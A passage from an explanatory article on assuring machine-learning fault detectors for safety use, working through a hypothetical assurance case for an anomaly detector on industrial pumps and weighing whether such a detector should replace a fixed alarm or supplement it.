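3. Show that the data suit those requirements.
4. Justify how the team trained and selected the model.
5. Verify the model on data that the developers did not use.
6. Check that it works once installed in the real system.

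A requirement at stage 2 of AMLAS might be to detect 90% of cavitation events at least eight hours before the pump loses flow. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) notes that AMLAS always bases such requirements on performance and robustness. For a pump, robustness would include the detector giving the same answer on hot and cold days.

The process produces 34 documents or other items of evidence, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies it in full to a car's pedestrian emergency braking system. The templates use Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram in which each claim branches into narrower claims until every branch ends in evidence. The diagram makes missing evidence easy to see, which is useful when real faults are scarce.

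AMLAS covers supervised models that stop learning before use. An anomaly detector is not supervised, so engineers would have to adapt the stages on data and training. AMLAS also cannot supply missing evidence. If nobody has recorded a cracked shaft, the safety argument diagram will only show that the evidence is missing.

### An assurance case for a pump detector

A hypothetical plant has 20 large pumps that move a flammable liquid. Its owner wants a detector to warn operators of developing faults, while the fixed alarms stay in service. The main claim is that the detector makes severe accidents less likely without making anything else worse.

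The team lists three hazards: a fire after a seal fails, overheating downstream after the flow stops, and metal thrown out by a breaking shaft. It then identifies the pump faults that could cause each one. These include worn bearings, which let the shaft wobble and can destroy the seal.

The team creates 60 injected events for each fault mode it can reproduce, 15 at each of four severities, and looks for real recordings to compare them with.

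| Failure mode | Injected events | Real recordings for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Cavitation | 60 overlays | Manufacturer's suction tests on the same model of pump |
| Bearing wear | 60 overlays | Six worn bearings run on a test rig |
| Gas in the casing | 60 simulated faults | Three short staged events on a spare pump |
| Seal leak | 60 simulated faults | One of two leaks in the plant's records |
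| Cracked shaft | None | None |

If the detector catches all 60 events of one mode, the formula gives a detection rate above 95% for events generated the same way. Catching all 15 events at any one severity shows only that the rate is above 82%. The team withholds the second recorded leak from everyone who builds the simulator or the detector. Catching that leak would be reassuring, but one success shows only that the rate is above 5%.

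To check that injected faults resemble real ones, the engineers write down what their model predicts for each sensor before looking at a real recording. They then compare the size, timing and order of the predicted and recorded changes. The staged events and suction tests are mild because severe ones could wreck the pump, so the comparison provides little evidence about the most severe injected events.

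In a blind test, a separate team chooses 29 injected events and mixes them with harmless ones, such as a valve adjustment or a stuck sensor. The team inserts them into the operators' displays during ordinary shifts, with a supervisor ready to prevent an unnecessary shutdown. If the operators respond correctly and in time to all 29, that is evidence that the detector and the staff together handle more than 90% of such events. Operators who know that tests are under way may be more alert than they would be after three years without a severe fault.

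In a trial without authority, the detector runs on live data for a year before operators see any alerts, and only the project engineers see its output. That gives 20 pump-years. If the engineers count 25 false alarms, they can say with 95% confidence that the long-run rate is below 1.8 per pump per year, assuming the alarms are independent. The trial yields far less evidence about detection. If each pump averages one severe fault every ten years, the expected number during the trial is two, and there is a 14% chance of none. The engineers should also inspect some pumps that never set off an alert, to look for missed faults.

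The old fixed alarms serve as a backup. They keep their own sensors and limits, and the detector cannot silence them, so a fault that the detector misses can still trigger them. However, operators may start to doubt a fixed alarm when the detector is quiet. The plant can check this by comparing how quickly operators respond to fixed alarms before and after it introduces the detector.

A new impeller, a replaced sensor or a different liquid triggers a new round of tests. After retraining, the team repeats every test, not just the one for the fault it was trying to fix. TR 5469 warns that training data added to reduce one risk can affect how the model handles others.

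The next table shows how far each item supports the case.

| Evidence | Claim it supports | Claim still unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard and failure mode review | The tests address the severe faults the team knows of | The list is complete |
| Injected events | The detector catches over 95% of events made this way, in four modes | It catches 95% of real faults, or any cracked shafts |
| Comparison with real recordings | Mild injected events resemble real ones | Severe injected events do too |
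| Blind tests | Staff respond correctly to over 90% of injected events | They will respond as well years later |
| One-year trial | False alarms stay below 1.8 per pump per year | The detector catches real severe faults |
| Fixed alarms | The old protection still works if the detector fails | Staff will trust the old alarms as much as before |
| Retesting after changes | The detector still passes its tests | Staff will notice every change that matters |

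This evidence is enough for the plant to use the detector as an additional warning, because the plant's safety calculation doesn't assume any detection rate for real faults. It would not support removing the fixed alarms, because the safety case would then depend on the claims in the right-hand column.

### Replacing a safeguard or adding to it

The argument for allowing replacement is that existing safeguards have weaknesses. In data from one Super Puma helicopter, the new detector flagged a cracked bevel pinion that the old monitoring system had missed. Keeping both systems also adds work. In the 2008 helicopter trial, staff who had to check both lists could have faced more than 3,000 alerts. If a detector is better than a fixed alarm, requiring the alarm forever may make operators less attentive and the plant less safe. TR 5469 is compatible with this view, because it allows some machine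 learning even in automatic safety functions if developers meet suitable extra requirements.

The opposing argument is that the two choices have very different consequences if the tests were too optimistic. Suppose a fixed alarm catches 70% of severe faults, tests on injected events suggest that the detector catches 90%, and the alarm would catch half of the faults the detector misses.

| | Detector catches 90% of real faults | Detector catches 60% of real faults |
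|---|---|---|
| Fixed alarm only | 70% | 70% |
| Detector replaces alarm | 90% | 60% |
| Both | 95% | 80% |

Replacing the old safeguard with the detector improves protection if the 90% figure is right, but weakens it if the true figure is 60%. Adding the detector alongside the old safeguard helps in both cases, provided staff keep responding to the alarm. The old safeguard may also detect a fault that a generally better detector misses. In the first helicopter trial, only the old system detected the damaged hinge bearings in a tail rotor.

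The second argument is stronger for severe faults, because plants see too few of them to measure what share only the old alarm would catch. To show with 95% confidence that this share is below 1%, a plant would have to record 299 severe faults and find none that only the old alarm caught. Replacing an alarm is easier to justify where real faults are common or a mistake does little harm. For example, a plant could retire a fixed alarm for a clogged filter after a few dozen real blockages, if the detector caught every one before the alarm did, and keep the high-pressure shutdown.
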